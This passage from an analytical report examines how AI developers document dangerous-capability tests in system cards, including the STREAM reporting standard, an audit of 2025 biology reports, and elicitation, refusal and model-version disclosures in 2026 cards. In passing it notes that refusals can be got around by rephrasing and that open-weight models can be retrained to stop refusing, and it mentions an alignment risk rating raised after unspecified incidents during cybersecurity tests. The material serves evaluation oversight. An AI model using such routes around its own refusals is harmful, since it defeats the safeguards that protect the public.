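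Anthropic has moved in a similar direction by another route. Under the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it regularly publishes comprehensive Risk Reports on all its models. When it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic says this explanation may appear "in our System Card or elsewhere". The main argument about risk is now in the periodic report, and the card amends it.

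Readers of the June card need other documents to follow all of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic refers them to its launch blog post for its reasoning on the new biology and cyber filters, and to a section of the February 2026 Risk Report for its reasoning on the filter on building rival models. In April, Anthropic published its detailed argument about misalignment in a separate supplement to the Mythos Preview card. In June, it put an update of about five pages in the card itself. The September card had a shorter update, which followed a new Risk Report in August.

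This makes even a simple rating hard to follow. In the executive summary of the June card, Anthropic writes that its overall assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the same model, Fable 5, had been assessed at "very low" alignment risk. In September, Anthropic announced that it now rated the risk "low rather than very low", citing the August Risk Report's explanation that uncertainty had grown after incidents during cybersecurity tests. The most likely explanation is loose wording in the June summary. But someone who compared the June and September summaries would see "low" in both, and could easily miss that the company thought its models had become riskier.

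OpenAI instead adds later products to an existing card. It documented two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to the Astra card on September 22. A week later it added another appendix for dots, its always-on personal agents, which run on Astra. This avoids a lot of repetition when the underlying model is the same, as with dots. But a product can then have safety documentation without a card under its own name, so a search for missing cards has to include the appendices of earlier cards.

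### Late and missing cards

Three releases in 2025 drew criticism because people could use the model before they could read about its tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published the six-page card 22 days later, on April 16. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google opened the model to free users within days rather than limiting it to a small group of testers, so the distinction between experimental release and general availability mattered little. Google published the fuller account in June, with the six chemical and biological tests that Reed and colleagues later redrew.

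OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said it would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. This is a better argument than Google's, because if a developer has tested a stronger model and found it below a threshold, a weaker one is unlikely to be above it. Two days later OpenAI published the card for o3, which was stronger at reasoning. However, the argument also depends on GPT-4.1 being weaker in the dangerous subjects, and a reader can't check that without scores. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to a web page of safety results, but these covered matters such as refusals, jailbreaks and factual errors.

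Anthropic still published cards in the same situation. It judged that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise describes that model as less capable than the company's larger models. In both cases Anthropic could state the comparison briefly and rely on the earlier analysis.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published its card on August 20, six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said publicly that it had run dangerous capability evaluations. That answered the question of whether xAI had tested the model, but not what it had found. xAI was also presenting Grok 4 as one of the strongest models in the world, so OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 could not have applied.

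More recently, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but left out the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. Leaving out a stronger variant can hide an important result. In the GPT-5.5 card, the standard model scored below the expert baseline on the tacit knowledge test with refusals excluded, while Pro scored just above it.

Chinese and European developers that publish their models' weights have tended to write technical papers instead of system cards. The 2025 papers on R1 from DeepSeek, Qwen3 from Alibaba and Magistral from the French company Mistral describe training methods and report scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. None of these papers reports a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

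DeepSeek later added safety tests to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The tests mostly examine how the model responds to harmful requests. They are a weak substitute for capability tests when a model's weights are public, because anyone with modest skill and equipment can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without making the model generally available. The company said it was important to document what the model could do while it prepared safeguards for later releases. A card may be most useful to people outside the company at this stage, because the decision about wider release is still open.

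### Whether a longer card is more informative

Critics of the Mythos Preview card complained that only seven of its 244 pages support its central claim, that the model is exceptionally good at hacking. The count is correct, since the cyber chapter runs from page 47 to page 53 of the corrected version. Anthropic gave hacking ability as the main reason for withholding the model from the public, so this was the evidence most readers would have looked for. The chapter on the model's welfare is more than five times as long, and two pages of the card describe how the model responds to a user who repeatedly types "hi".

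But the complaint is based only on the card. Anthropic described the cyber findings in a detailed technical blog post released at the same time, and refers readers to it. The share of pages is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence Anthropic disclosed. A fairer criticism is that Anthropic announced its most unusual decision in the card but put much of the support for it in the blog post, while including a great deal in the card that had no bearing on the decision.

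Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, again share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's biology results at length. Teams with access to the model worked on two research scenarios, and graders assessed their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

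This is a lot of information, much of it more relevant than a benchmark score. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion. Without an answer, readers can tell that the model has improved and that Anthropic was not alarmed, but not how close the model came to CB-2. If the next model saves 25 working days and a report scores 5 for feasibility, they won't know whether that should change the conclusion.

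Length also affects how people read. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* has a section headed "Another Week Another Giant System Card", in which Mowshowitz skims whatever had changed little since the previous cards. The November review again concentrates on what was new. If someone who has reviewed many of these cards at length skips parts, most other readers probably skip more. Anthropic published at least five system cards between June 9 and November 9, 2026, for Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Skipping the familiar parts is sensible, but an unchanged test may deserve a second look because the model has changed. This could apply to the feasibility score, if models keep improving while the teams and the marking scheme stay the same.

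Reordering the chapters may help readers more than cutting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 put more than twenty sections of ordinary benchmarks directly after the introduction. Anthropic's 2026 cards put the tests tied to its safety framework there instead and the benchmarks near the end, so readers can reach the safety tests without going through the benchmarks first.

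Six pages on a whole model, or two on its biology tests, are too few to describe the tasks, explain why they matter and argue from the results to a conclusion about risk. But the details that made the most difference in the re-analyses above take up almost no space. The number of questions, the number of attempts, the answer format, the model version and the human score would fit in one row of a table, so a developer has room for them in a six-page card as well as a 300-page one. Anthropic could also give the number Mowshowitz asked for in one sentence.

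## The STREAM criteria and an audit of three 2025 reports

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. It measures disclosure more directly than a page count does. Two months later, three of the eight authors used it to grade the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published on their leading models earlier that year.

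### Who wrote the standard, and how

McCaslin works independently. Of the other seven authors, two work at METR, two at SecureBio, one at Stanford University and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti of GovAI, had written in 2024 for analysing published tests of whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction. The three lead authors each extended it separately, adding shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports and the details they had found most useful for interpreting results. They then merged the drafts and asked 23 outside experts for comments.

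The experts came from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. The authors also consulted people who knew how the major companies run their biology tests, and changed or removed criteria flagged as too sensitive to publish. The industry's participation makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the standard as impractical. It also gave people from the industry some say in what outsiders should expect of companies.

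McCaslin and colleagues wanted criteria that a developer could not satisfy with vague text. They ask what experience the question writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer built the test. They also wanted to add little work for safety teams, which often prepare these reports against a commercial deadline. They wrote a sample answer for every criterion, using invented companies and models, and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The standard comes with a three-page fill-in template.

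The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks. For human uplift studies, it offers preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run them, but no graded criteria. Reports on these studies need details that a benchmark checklist would miss. For example, a trial lasting a few days may be a poor guide to what a novice could learn over months, and participants usually have to make a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent. Many interviewees strongly doubted that planning an attack on paper is a good proxy for carrying one out.

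STREAM also requires a report to stand alone, so that readers can find all the evidence in one place. A developer that leaves out the expert scores for a benchmark gets no credit for them, even if the benchmark's original paper contains them. This rule is demanding for companies that spread their evidence over several documents. Anthropic, for example, would get no credit in 2026 for reasoning that appears only in a Risk Report and not in the system card under review.

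### Criteria and grades

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that each test concerns, the scores that would count for or against a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| 2. Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key, and who or what marked the answers, how, and how reliably |
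| 3. Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for getting the model's best performance |
| 4. Model performance | 3 | Summary scores, uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| 5. Baseline performance | 5 | The human sample, its scores and its testing conditions, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
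| 6. Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time available for review, and any disagreements |

Some of the criteria are alternatives. Three apply when people mark the answers, and three others when a model does. Three apply when the developer reports human scores, and two others when it does not. At most 23 criteria can therefore apply to a test with a single method of marking, and at most 20 to a multiple-choice test, which needs no grader.

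For each criterion, STREAM lists the details required as a "minimum" and a longer set required for "full credit". A report that contains everything in the minimum partially satisfies the criterion and gets half a point. A full point requires the minimum and all or most of the further details. OpenAI's description of the protein binding test for GPT-5.5 would probably get half a point on answer format and scoring (2.ii), because it explains the task but leaves out the marking rule.

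A developer earns the half point only by giving every detail in the minimum. If the minimum consists of five details and a developer gives four, it gets nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, and they added the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. A developer that withholds a sensitive detail can still get credit if an independent party attests to having seen it.

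### What a full point requires

Six of the criteria cover the details that mattered most in the re-analyses above, as well as what would have changed the developer's mind.

| Criterion | Half a point | Further details for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation (3.iii) | How the testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, and any tools, scaffold or fine-tuning they used | The same in close detail, including example prompts where possible, fine-tuning data, limits on tokens or time, and sampling settings |
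| Uncertainty (4.ii) | A confidence interval with its level, or another suitable measure | The number of runs, with the uncertainty in text, a table or a clearly labelled chart |
| Human sample (5.i-a) | The number of people and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Human scores (5.i-b) | Suitable summary scores | Their uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the model's test |
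| Human testing conditions (5.i-c) | The time allowed and the resources available | Incentives, the time people actually spent on a typical question, and any problems |
| Falsification (6.ii) | What results or other evidence could have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance, in public or with a credible outside party |

In STREAM's elicitation criterion, the token limit is one of the further details that count only towards the full point. A developer could omit it and still get full marks, because reporting "most" of those details is enough. That would be too lenient for hacking tests, where the limit matters a great deal, but it may do less harm for the biology benchmarks that STREAM covers.

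The uncertainty criterion has a similar gap. STREAM lets the developer choose the measure and encourages an explanation only when the choice is unusual. A margin that covers only the variation between runs, like SecureBio's for GPT-5.5, could therefore earn a full point. Criterion 2.i helps because it requires the number of questions, which a reader can use to work out the wider margin for a different set of questions.

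The baseline criteria better address the problems that re-analysis has uncovered. To get full marks on human scores, a developer would have to disclose that experts took a test in a different format from the model, or that each expert answered only some of the questions. A developer without human scores must explain why and provide another way to interpret the result. Comparison with a stronger model is acceptable for a model behind the frontier. For frontier models, STREAM warns that comparing each release with other models can hide how high the scores have become in absolute terms. Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro had this weakness.

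The falsification criterion covers what Mowshowitz wanted to know about Claude Fable 5.2. In STREAM's sample answer, an invented developer tells the British and American government testing institutes in advance that it will raise its model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points, and that red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

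Even when a report gives a threshold for each test, a reader still needs to know what would have changed the overall rating, such as whether a model that crossed the thresholds on two of six tests would have been rated differently if it had crossed a third. Developers do not have to register this in advance. STREAM grades what a developer discloses, not how it ran the tests, so a developer can get the full point by stating what would have changed its conclusion and admitting that it told nobody beforehand.

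### How the audit worked

Reed and colleagues graded OpenAI's report on o3 (April 16, 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (May 22) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 27). All three companies had voluntarily committed to test for chemical and biological risks. Each report was public, covered a frontier model and contained enough about these tests for a useful comparison with STREAM.

That last condition excluded companies that had published no report on their flagship model or had said too little about biology to grade. The three reports were among the most detailed available, so a random sample of frontier developers would probably have scored worse. All three also predate STREAM, so the grades describe how the companies reported before the standard existed.

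Two analysts graded most tests independently. For each criterion, they noted the relevant text, tables or charts in the report, chose a grade and wrote a short reason. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was limited. All three authors then reviewed every grade together, settling disagreements by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases.

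Reed and colleagues then sent each company's safety team a summary of the grades and the reasons for them, and considered any objections before finalising the grades. The paper's main text does not say what the companies objected to or whether any grade changed. Five days after first posting the paper, they added a spreadsheet that gives their reasons for each criterion, so others can dispute individual grades.

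The tests range from questions on laboratory virology, which all three developers used in some form, to short computational biology tasks that Anthropic built with the firm Faculty.ai. The audit excluded red-teaming and uplift studies. This matters most for Anthropic, which had run a controlled trial of whether Claude helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The trial was closer than any of the benchmarks to what Anthropic's capability threshold describes, but it could not affect Anthropic's grades.

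### What the three reports contained

To see what was already practical, Reed and colleagues took the best grade any test in the reports had earned on each criterion. By this measure, the developers had fully satisfied eight of the 23 criteria and partially satisfied another eight. Every test failed the remaining seven.

A hypothetical report that combined the best treatment of each criterion from the audited reports would score 12 out of 23 points, still well short of what STREAM describes as sufficient for independent scrutiny. The real reports contained considerably less about any one test.

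| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied | Criteria that applied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench biology tests, its highest count | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and a weapons-knowledge benchmark, its highest counts | 5 | 19 | 26% |
| Best of all three | Any | 16 | 23 | 70% |

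It is easy to read too much into these shares because a half point counts as a success. The five criteria credited to Gemini could be worth anything from 2.5 to 5 points. The totals also add up only if each row includes the five criteria on interpretation, which the graders assessed once for the whole report, so a developer with a good general discussion of its conclusions would get credit for it again on every test.

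Two of the totals of applicable criteria look wrong. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA had open-ended answers, which need grading, and a human baseline, so all 23 criteria should apply to it. LAB-Bench is normally multiple-choice, which would leave 20 for Opus 4. Reed and colleagues may have swapped the two figures. If they did, OpenAI's score falls from 55% to 48% and Anthropic's rises from 48% to 55%. Either way, the difference is too small to justify ranking one company above the other, and Google DeepMind is well behind both.

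OpenAI's two results differ more from each other than the better one differs from Anthropic's. Sensitivity may explain part of this, because the long-form questions deal with creating a biological threat, while ProtocolQA deals with ordinary laboratory procedures. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that omissions in general occur because several internal teams and outside testers run and review these tests under intense time pressure. If so, a shared template would help, because people writing separate parts of a report would at least start from the same list.

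#### Three accounts of one virology test

All three reports include a version of SecureBio's virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it omitted human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave. A reader needs both to tell whether a model really outperforms experts, so no single report is enough.

Leaving out the human scores was the more serious omission, because readers who know the number of questions can estimate a rough confidence interval from the standard error formula, but they cannot calculate a missing expert score. Google DeepMind could have added expert scores from other publications in one line, as Reed and colleagues later did, though it would also have had to mention the difference in answer format.

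#### Details missing from every report

The auditors discuss at length three of the seven criteria that every report failed. The first is whether the report includes a sample test question (1.iii). No developer printed a question from any of the tests, even from private benchmarks such as Anthropic's 33 questions on bioweapons, which readers cannot see elsewhere. A developer could have earned half a point by printing a question with the dangerous parts redacted, if readers could still see how hard the task was. OpenAI had done this in a 2024 study of biological threats.

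A published question may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then answer it from memory. That is a good reason to keep most of a test private, but a developer can still publish one question and leave it out of future scoring.

Developers often gave some basic information on elicitation (3.iii), but no report included the complete minimum list for any test, so all three scored zero. The all-or-nothing minimum makes the reports look less informative here than they were. Still, readers could not judge from any of them how thorough the elicitation had been.

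The failure on falsification (6.ii) is more surprising, because Anthropic had published a threshold for each of its benchmarks and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Neither explained which combination of results would have led to a different rating. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than follow a fixed rule. They ask companies to draw up a public list beforehand of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. A company could revise its list as it learned more.

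This is the hardest of the three gaps to close by better writing. A developer can copy the number of questions from a benchmark's original paper or ask its engineers for the prompts, but it can't report what would have changed the rating if the people deciding on the rating never discussed it.

Forecasts were less of a problem. STREAM requires a developer to predict how its models will improve in the near future (6.iii), and McCaslin and colleagues credit OpenAI and Anthropic with already stating how long they expected a model just below a threshold to stay there. Their willingness to publish uncertain forecasts suggests that uncertainty alone did not keep the two companies from describing the results that would have changed a rating.

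### How far the grades can be trusted

All three auditors helped write the standard. Righetti had also written the checklist behind it and is the corresponding author of both papers. Because the auditors know what each criterion was meant to require, their grades should be faithful to its intent. But the audit doesn't show whether someone who had not helped write the standard would give the same grades working only from its published wording.

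There is little other evidence on that point. Before finishing the standard, McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two recent model reports and clarified the wording in response to their comments, but they do not say how often the five agreed. Reed and colleagues do not give an agreement rate for their two analysts in the paper either, although they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades. STREAM requires developers to report this figure when people grade a test (2.iv-c).

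The STREAM criteria came partly from shortcomings seen in recent model reports, and drafts of them were tried out on several existing reports. An audit of reports from the same period was therefore bound to find some of those shortcomings. The seven criteria that every report failed show real gaps, but a different list would have produced a different total. The differences between companies are more informative, since the same list applied to all of them.

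Two features of the process probably make the grades too generous. A company has little reason to challenge a grade that is too high, so the companies' review was more likely to correct harsh mistakes than lenient ones. Some criteria also require details only where they are relevant, such as problems that came up while the experts were taking the test. If a developer reports no problems, an outsider usually cannot tell whether there were none or the developer left them out. McCaslin and colleagues concede that such omissions may not affect the score.

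The strict minimum has the opposite effect, as the elicitation grades show, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Readers can partly avoid the problem by relying on the findings that need the least judgement, such as whether a report prints a sample question. People can reasonably disagree about whether a report describes its prompts in a high degree of detail, and often about whether a criterion earns half a point or a full one.

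Auditing errors are also fairly unlikely to explain Google DeepMind's low counts. Its best test would meet half of the 19 applicable criteria only if the auditors had wrongly failed it on about five of them. Only one analyst did the first pass, so a few errors are plausible, but five wrongly failed criteria on one test would be a lot.

The counts don't show how much a missing detail matters. The time that staff had to consider the results before release (6.iv) has the same weight as the answer format (2.ii), although the format obscured o3's improvement over o1. Two reports could score equally even if one lacks some background on the expert sample and the other lacks the information needed to interpret any of its results. A standard meant for ranking companies would need weights, and choosing them would add another subjective step.

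Reed and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from an audit of one domain in three reports published within a few months. They say that reporting on cyber or AI research tests may have different gaps. Their impression was that reports were becoming more detailed over time. The audit is good evidence of what three relatively open companies published about their biology benchmarks in the first half of 2025, but weak evidence about those companies a year later.

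Some criterion numbers in the audit also differ from those in STREAM. The sample question is criterion 1.iii in STREAM, but the auditors sometimes label it 1.i or 1.ii. They also label human baseline scores 5.ii-a instead of 5.i-b.

### Later use of the standard

McCaslin and colleagues called their standard version 1 and intended to revise it as the science of testing matured. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the audit on newer reports. Neither a second version nor a second audit seems to have followed, and the standard's web page lists no later version.

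Other researchers have cited STREAM without applying it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on measuring how much models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cites STREAM for the finding that no single model report satisfied its criteria. This is correct if it means that no report satisfied all of them, but a reader could easily think the reports satisfied none. The developers had fully satisfied eight criteria on at least one test. The finding covers only the three reports in the audit.

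*Evaluation Cards* (2026) compares STREAM with several other documentation schemes and concludes that it provides a framework for reporting, but neither a standard format for test-run data nor a tool for monitoring how developers report over time. The paper proposes a system with both, designed to be permissive rather than prescriptive. Such a system could track far more reports than three people can grade by hand. It would presumably be less useful for deciding whether a particular report is good enough, which is the purpose of STREAM's minimum requirements.

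Version 1 of STREAM would also be awkward to apply to some newer tests. STREAM treats human experts as the most informative comparison in most cases, but several of the GPT-5.5 tests involve design tasks for which OpenAI used a fixed success rate or a free software tool instead. STREAM allows this if the developer explains why it has no human scores, justifies the alternative and describes the main uncertainties. OpenAI gave a reason for the 50% threshold in its protein binding test, but the reason is an untested hypothesis, and a grader would have to decide whether that is enough for full marks.

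## What 2026 cards say about elicitation and the model version tested

Reed and colleagues gave each of the three 2025 reports less than half a point for elicitation. By July 2026, several developers were naming their scaffolds, their tools and the number of attempts they allowed. The Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared the flagship models of nine companies that month, collected these details on a one-page elicitation sheet. The sheet is a good place to start, but it includes no rating of how well each company explained its techniques, and its entry for GPT-5.5 does not fully match OpenAI's card.

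The Institute listed entries for five of the nine companies. It used Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, xAI's for Grok 4.1 and Meta's safety report on Muse Spark. For Google, it combined the short Gemini 3.1 Pro card with the longer framework report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. The Grok 4.1 card, from November 2025, is older than most of the others.

### Five developers side by side

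In this table, "reported" means the developer gives specific information for tests in at least two areas, such as biology and hacking. "Partly" means the developer gives information for only one area or only some of the testers, or only names a technique. The GPT-5.5 entries come from its system card. The other entries follow the Institute's descriptions and page ranges, so "not found" in those entries means the Institute lists nothing.

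| Detail | Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Partly, pp. 48–52 | Reported, pp. 25–26, 29–31, 37 | Not found | Reported, pp. 15–70 | Not found |
| Reasoning setting | Reported, pp. 15–25, 48–52 | Partly, pp. 4, 31–32 | Reported, card p. 8 | Partly, pp. 34–49 | Not found |
| Token or time limit | Not found | Partly, p. 34 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
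| Scaffold and tools | Reported, pp. 15–25, 48–52 | Reported, pp. 25–26, 29–32, 34–37 | Reported, framework report pp. 8–10, 13–15 | Reported, pp. 15–70 | Not found |
| Helpful-only or reduced-refusal model | Reported, pp. 15–43 | Partly, pp. 27, 33 | Not found | Reported, pp. 15–49 | Reported, pp. 3–4 |
| Prompts | Not found | Partly, pp. 21, 30 | Partly, framework report pp. 5–8 | Not found | Not found |
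| Fine-tuning to raise scores | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Whether the tested version was the released one | Partly, Index p. 29 | Partly, pp. 21, 27, 33 | Partly, Index p. 29 | Partly, Index p. 29 | Not found |

### Attempts and computing budget

The GPT-5.5 card gives token limits only for AISI's tests, which allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. The lack of limits for OpenAI's own tests is a serious gap for hacking, where AISI found in experiments that a larger token budget can raise a time horizon from 40 minutes to four hours.

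Developers disclose more about the number of attempts. The Future of Life Institute groups attempts with longer reasoning under "adapting test-time compute", but the two help a model in different ways. Thirty short attempts give it thirty chances to succeed by luck, while one long attempt lets it follow up a clue, notice a mistake and change course.

Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden string called a flag. Meta gives the fullest account. It allowed up to 100 flag submissions per challenge and reports every score from pass@1 to pass@30, so readers can choose the one that matches the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make. For Opus 4.7, the Institute describes the measure as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 with ten trials in another, and gives a pass@1 score of 96%. The second description is probably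 right. The difference hardly matters at a score that high, but on a harder test the same confusion could make a mediocre model look excellent. The Institute doesn't list the number of attempts for Grok 4.1.

OpenAI used its own selection of public challenges, and its description leaves the scoring method unclear. It made 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (complete attempts). A challenge solved once in 16 attempts would score 75% under the standard estimator, but 100% if OpenAI picked the 12 best attempts. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had saturated this test, so the method probably made little difference for this model, but it could affect comparisons with weaker ones.

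The sheet also lists multiple rollouts for OpenAI's AI research tests, but the card doesn't support this. OpenAI specifies pass@1 for one of the four tests and gives no number of attempts for the other three.

Reasoning settings can matter as much as the number of attempts. Anthropic used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, for most of its biology tests on Opus 4.7. According to the Institute, the hacking tests ran with thinking off and effort at the default level, although the model had a "think" tool for reasoning between steps. In its launch announcement, Anthropic recommended high or extra-high effort for coding and agent work, and it made extra-high the default in Claude Code, its coding tool. Claude Code users may therefore have got more reasoning out of the model than Anthropic's testers did.

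Anthropic wanted to compare Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview on the same tests, which gave it a reason to keep its settings stable. The comparison is fair if both models ran with the same settings, but it doesn't show how well Opus 4.7 could do at its highest effort, which a determined attacker would presumably choose.

More reasoning does not always improve results. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on each answer, and the model did significantly worse on hacking tasks with it. The model reached Google's alert threshold for hacking, an early-warning level below the capability threshold. If Google had tested only the Deep Think mode, it might have missed that the model had reached the alert threshold.

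For biology and AI research, the Institute lists only Deep Think results, both below the alert threshold. The AI research tasks also require tools and many steps, so Deep Think may have lowered the model's score there too. This is a guess, which Google could settle by publishing the scores from both modes.

### Scaffolds, tools and prompts

Four of the five developers describe their scaffolds in some way. For AI research, Google used METR's "Modular" scaffold with what it calls minimal modifications. It ran five of the seven research engineering tasks in RE-Bench, dropping the other two because they required internet access. Naming an outside scaffold lets readers look it up, and makes scores easier to compare across models if the modifications were minimal. For hacking, Google built its own controller, which makes the model plan in several stages and lets it run commands on Linux and Windows.

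These details come from the Gemini 3 Pro report. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google refers readers to that report for more information on the tests, so readers have to assume that the set-up stayed the same. Even if it did, a scaffold that suited one model may not suit its successor. Anthropic told users of Opus 4.7 to re-tune their prompts and harnesses because it follows instructions more literally than earlier models did. A developer that reuses an old scaffold can compare the two models more cleanly but may underestimate the new one.

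Meta used a ReAct agent, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. For hacking, the agent had full command-line access to Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in penetration-testing tools, and could install more software. Meta also used context compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long task so the model has room to continue. In biology, Meta gave some agents specialised computational tools but ran its most sensitive tests on an isolated cluster with no external tools.

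Meta describes the isolated tests as a lower-bound estimate. This does not undermine its rating, because the model already did well enough for Meta to treat it as high risk before safeguards, and more tools could only have strengthened that conclusion. Poor elicitation matters much more when a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold, as Google did in biology and OpenAI did for AI research.

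Prompts are the least reported detail. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 card that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", but it doesn't say which prompts it tried on which tests, and it prints no prompt for any of its dangerous capability tests. It comes closest to describing a prompt for CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in web applications, where it says it used the "zero-day" configuration. In that configuration, the model gets a general description of the task but no description of the flaw.

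The card mentions fine-tuning only as something that might bring out more ability. This omission may be reasonable for a model with closed weights, since most attackers could not fine-tune it freely, but it would be harder to defend for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Refusals and safeguards during the tests

xAI discloses less than the other four developers overall, but it does report using versions of Grok 4.1 without safeguards in its tests of dual-use capabilities. That removes one common reason to distrust a low score. It leaves others, since the Institute lists no scaffold for the hacking tests, and xAI used only the text questions from a virology test that normally includes images.

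OpenAI does the opposite, describing many tools and set-ups but saying less about the model version tested. The GPT-5.5 card mentions models with reduced refusals only when discussing the two government testers, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported its own biology results for a version of o3 without trained refusals. For GPT-5.5, it scored refusals on the tacit knowledge test both as successes and as failures. Counting every refusal as a success is a sound way to find the highest score the model could have reached without refusing. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but less well for agent tasks, where a model may refuse one step and carry on with the rest.

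The card describes two different arrangements for outside biology testers. CAISI had a reduced-refusal checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). SecureBio had access with the content filters off, but OpenAI does not say that the model itself refused less. The Institute's sheet combines the two, describing outside biology testers as having reduced-refusal checkpoints with content filtering disabled.

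Switching off a filter does not remove the refusals a model learned in training. In SecureBio's tests, the model still refused so often on one set of agent tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. CAISI avoided much of this problem in its manual hacking tests by starting with the launch version and switching to the reduced-refusal version whenever the launch version refused.

The Institute lists no helpful-only model for Google's tests. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its biology threshold mainly because the model's instructions were not novel, complete or detailed enough at critical stages. A model could omit those details because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to withhold them. Google told the Institute that outside testers worked without the relevant filters, but SecureBio's experience shows that this would not have removed the caution the model learned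 in training.

Anthropic says that while training Opus 4.7 it experimented with ways to selectively reduce the model's hacking ability, and that it released the model with safeguards that block high-risk requests. The Institute reports helpful-only variants in Anthropic's biology and AI research tests, but not in its hacking tests. A failed hacking task could therefore reflect limited skill, deliberately weakened skill or a refusal. A refusal is the least reassuring of the three, because an attacker can often get around it by rephrasing the request.

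### Whether the tested model was the released one

Developers keep training a model while they test it, so the scores in a card may come from a slightly different version than the one people use. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same version that went through their final round of safety tests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round, but described all the changes in the model's documentation.

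These statements probably come from the Institute's company survey rather than from the cards. The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are the same five for which the Institute has a statement about the version tested. It has one for Z.ai even though it found no details of Z.ai's tests.

OpenAI's card only partly supports the Institute's description. OpenAI says it ran its AI research tests on "final checkpoints" and gave both government testers a "representative launch checkpoint". It doesn't say which version produced its own biology and hacking scores. SecureBio tested two earlier checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its tests on the final one. OpenAI treats results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra computation could change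 the risk.

Google's admission that it changed the model should not count against it, because Google gives readers more information than xAI, which leaves the question open for Grok 4.1. But readers also need to know what Google changed and whether it repeated any tests. A late adjustment to the model's tone would matter little, but more training on code could make the hacking results out of date.

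### Naming a technique and describing it

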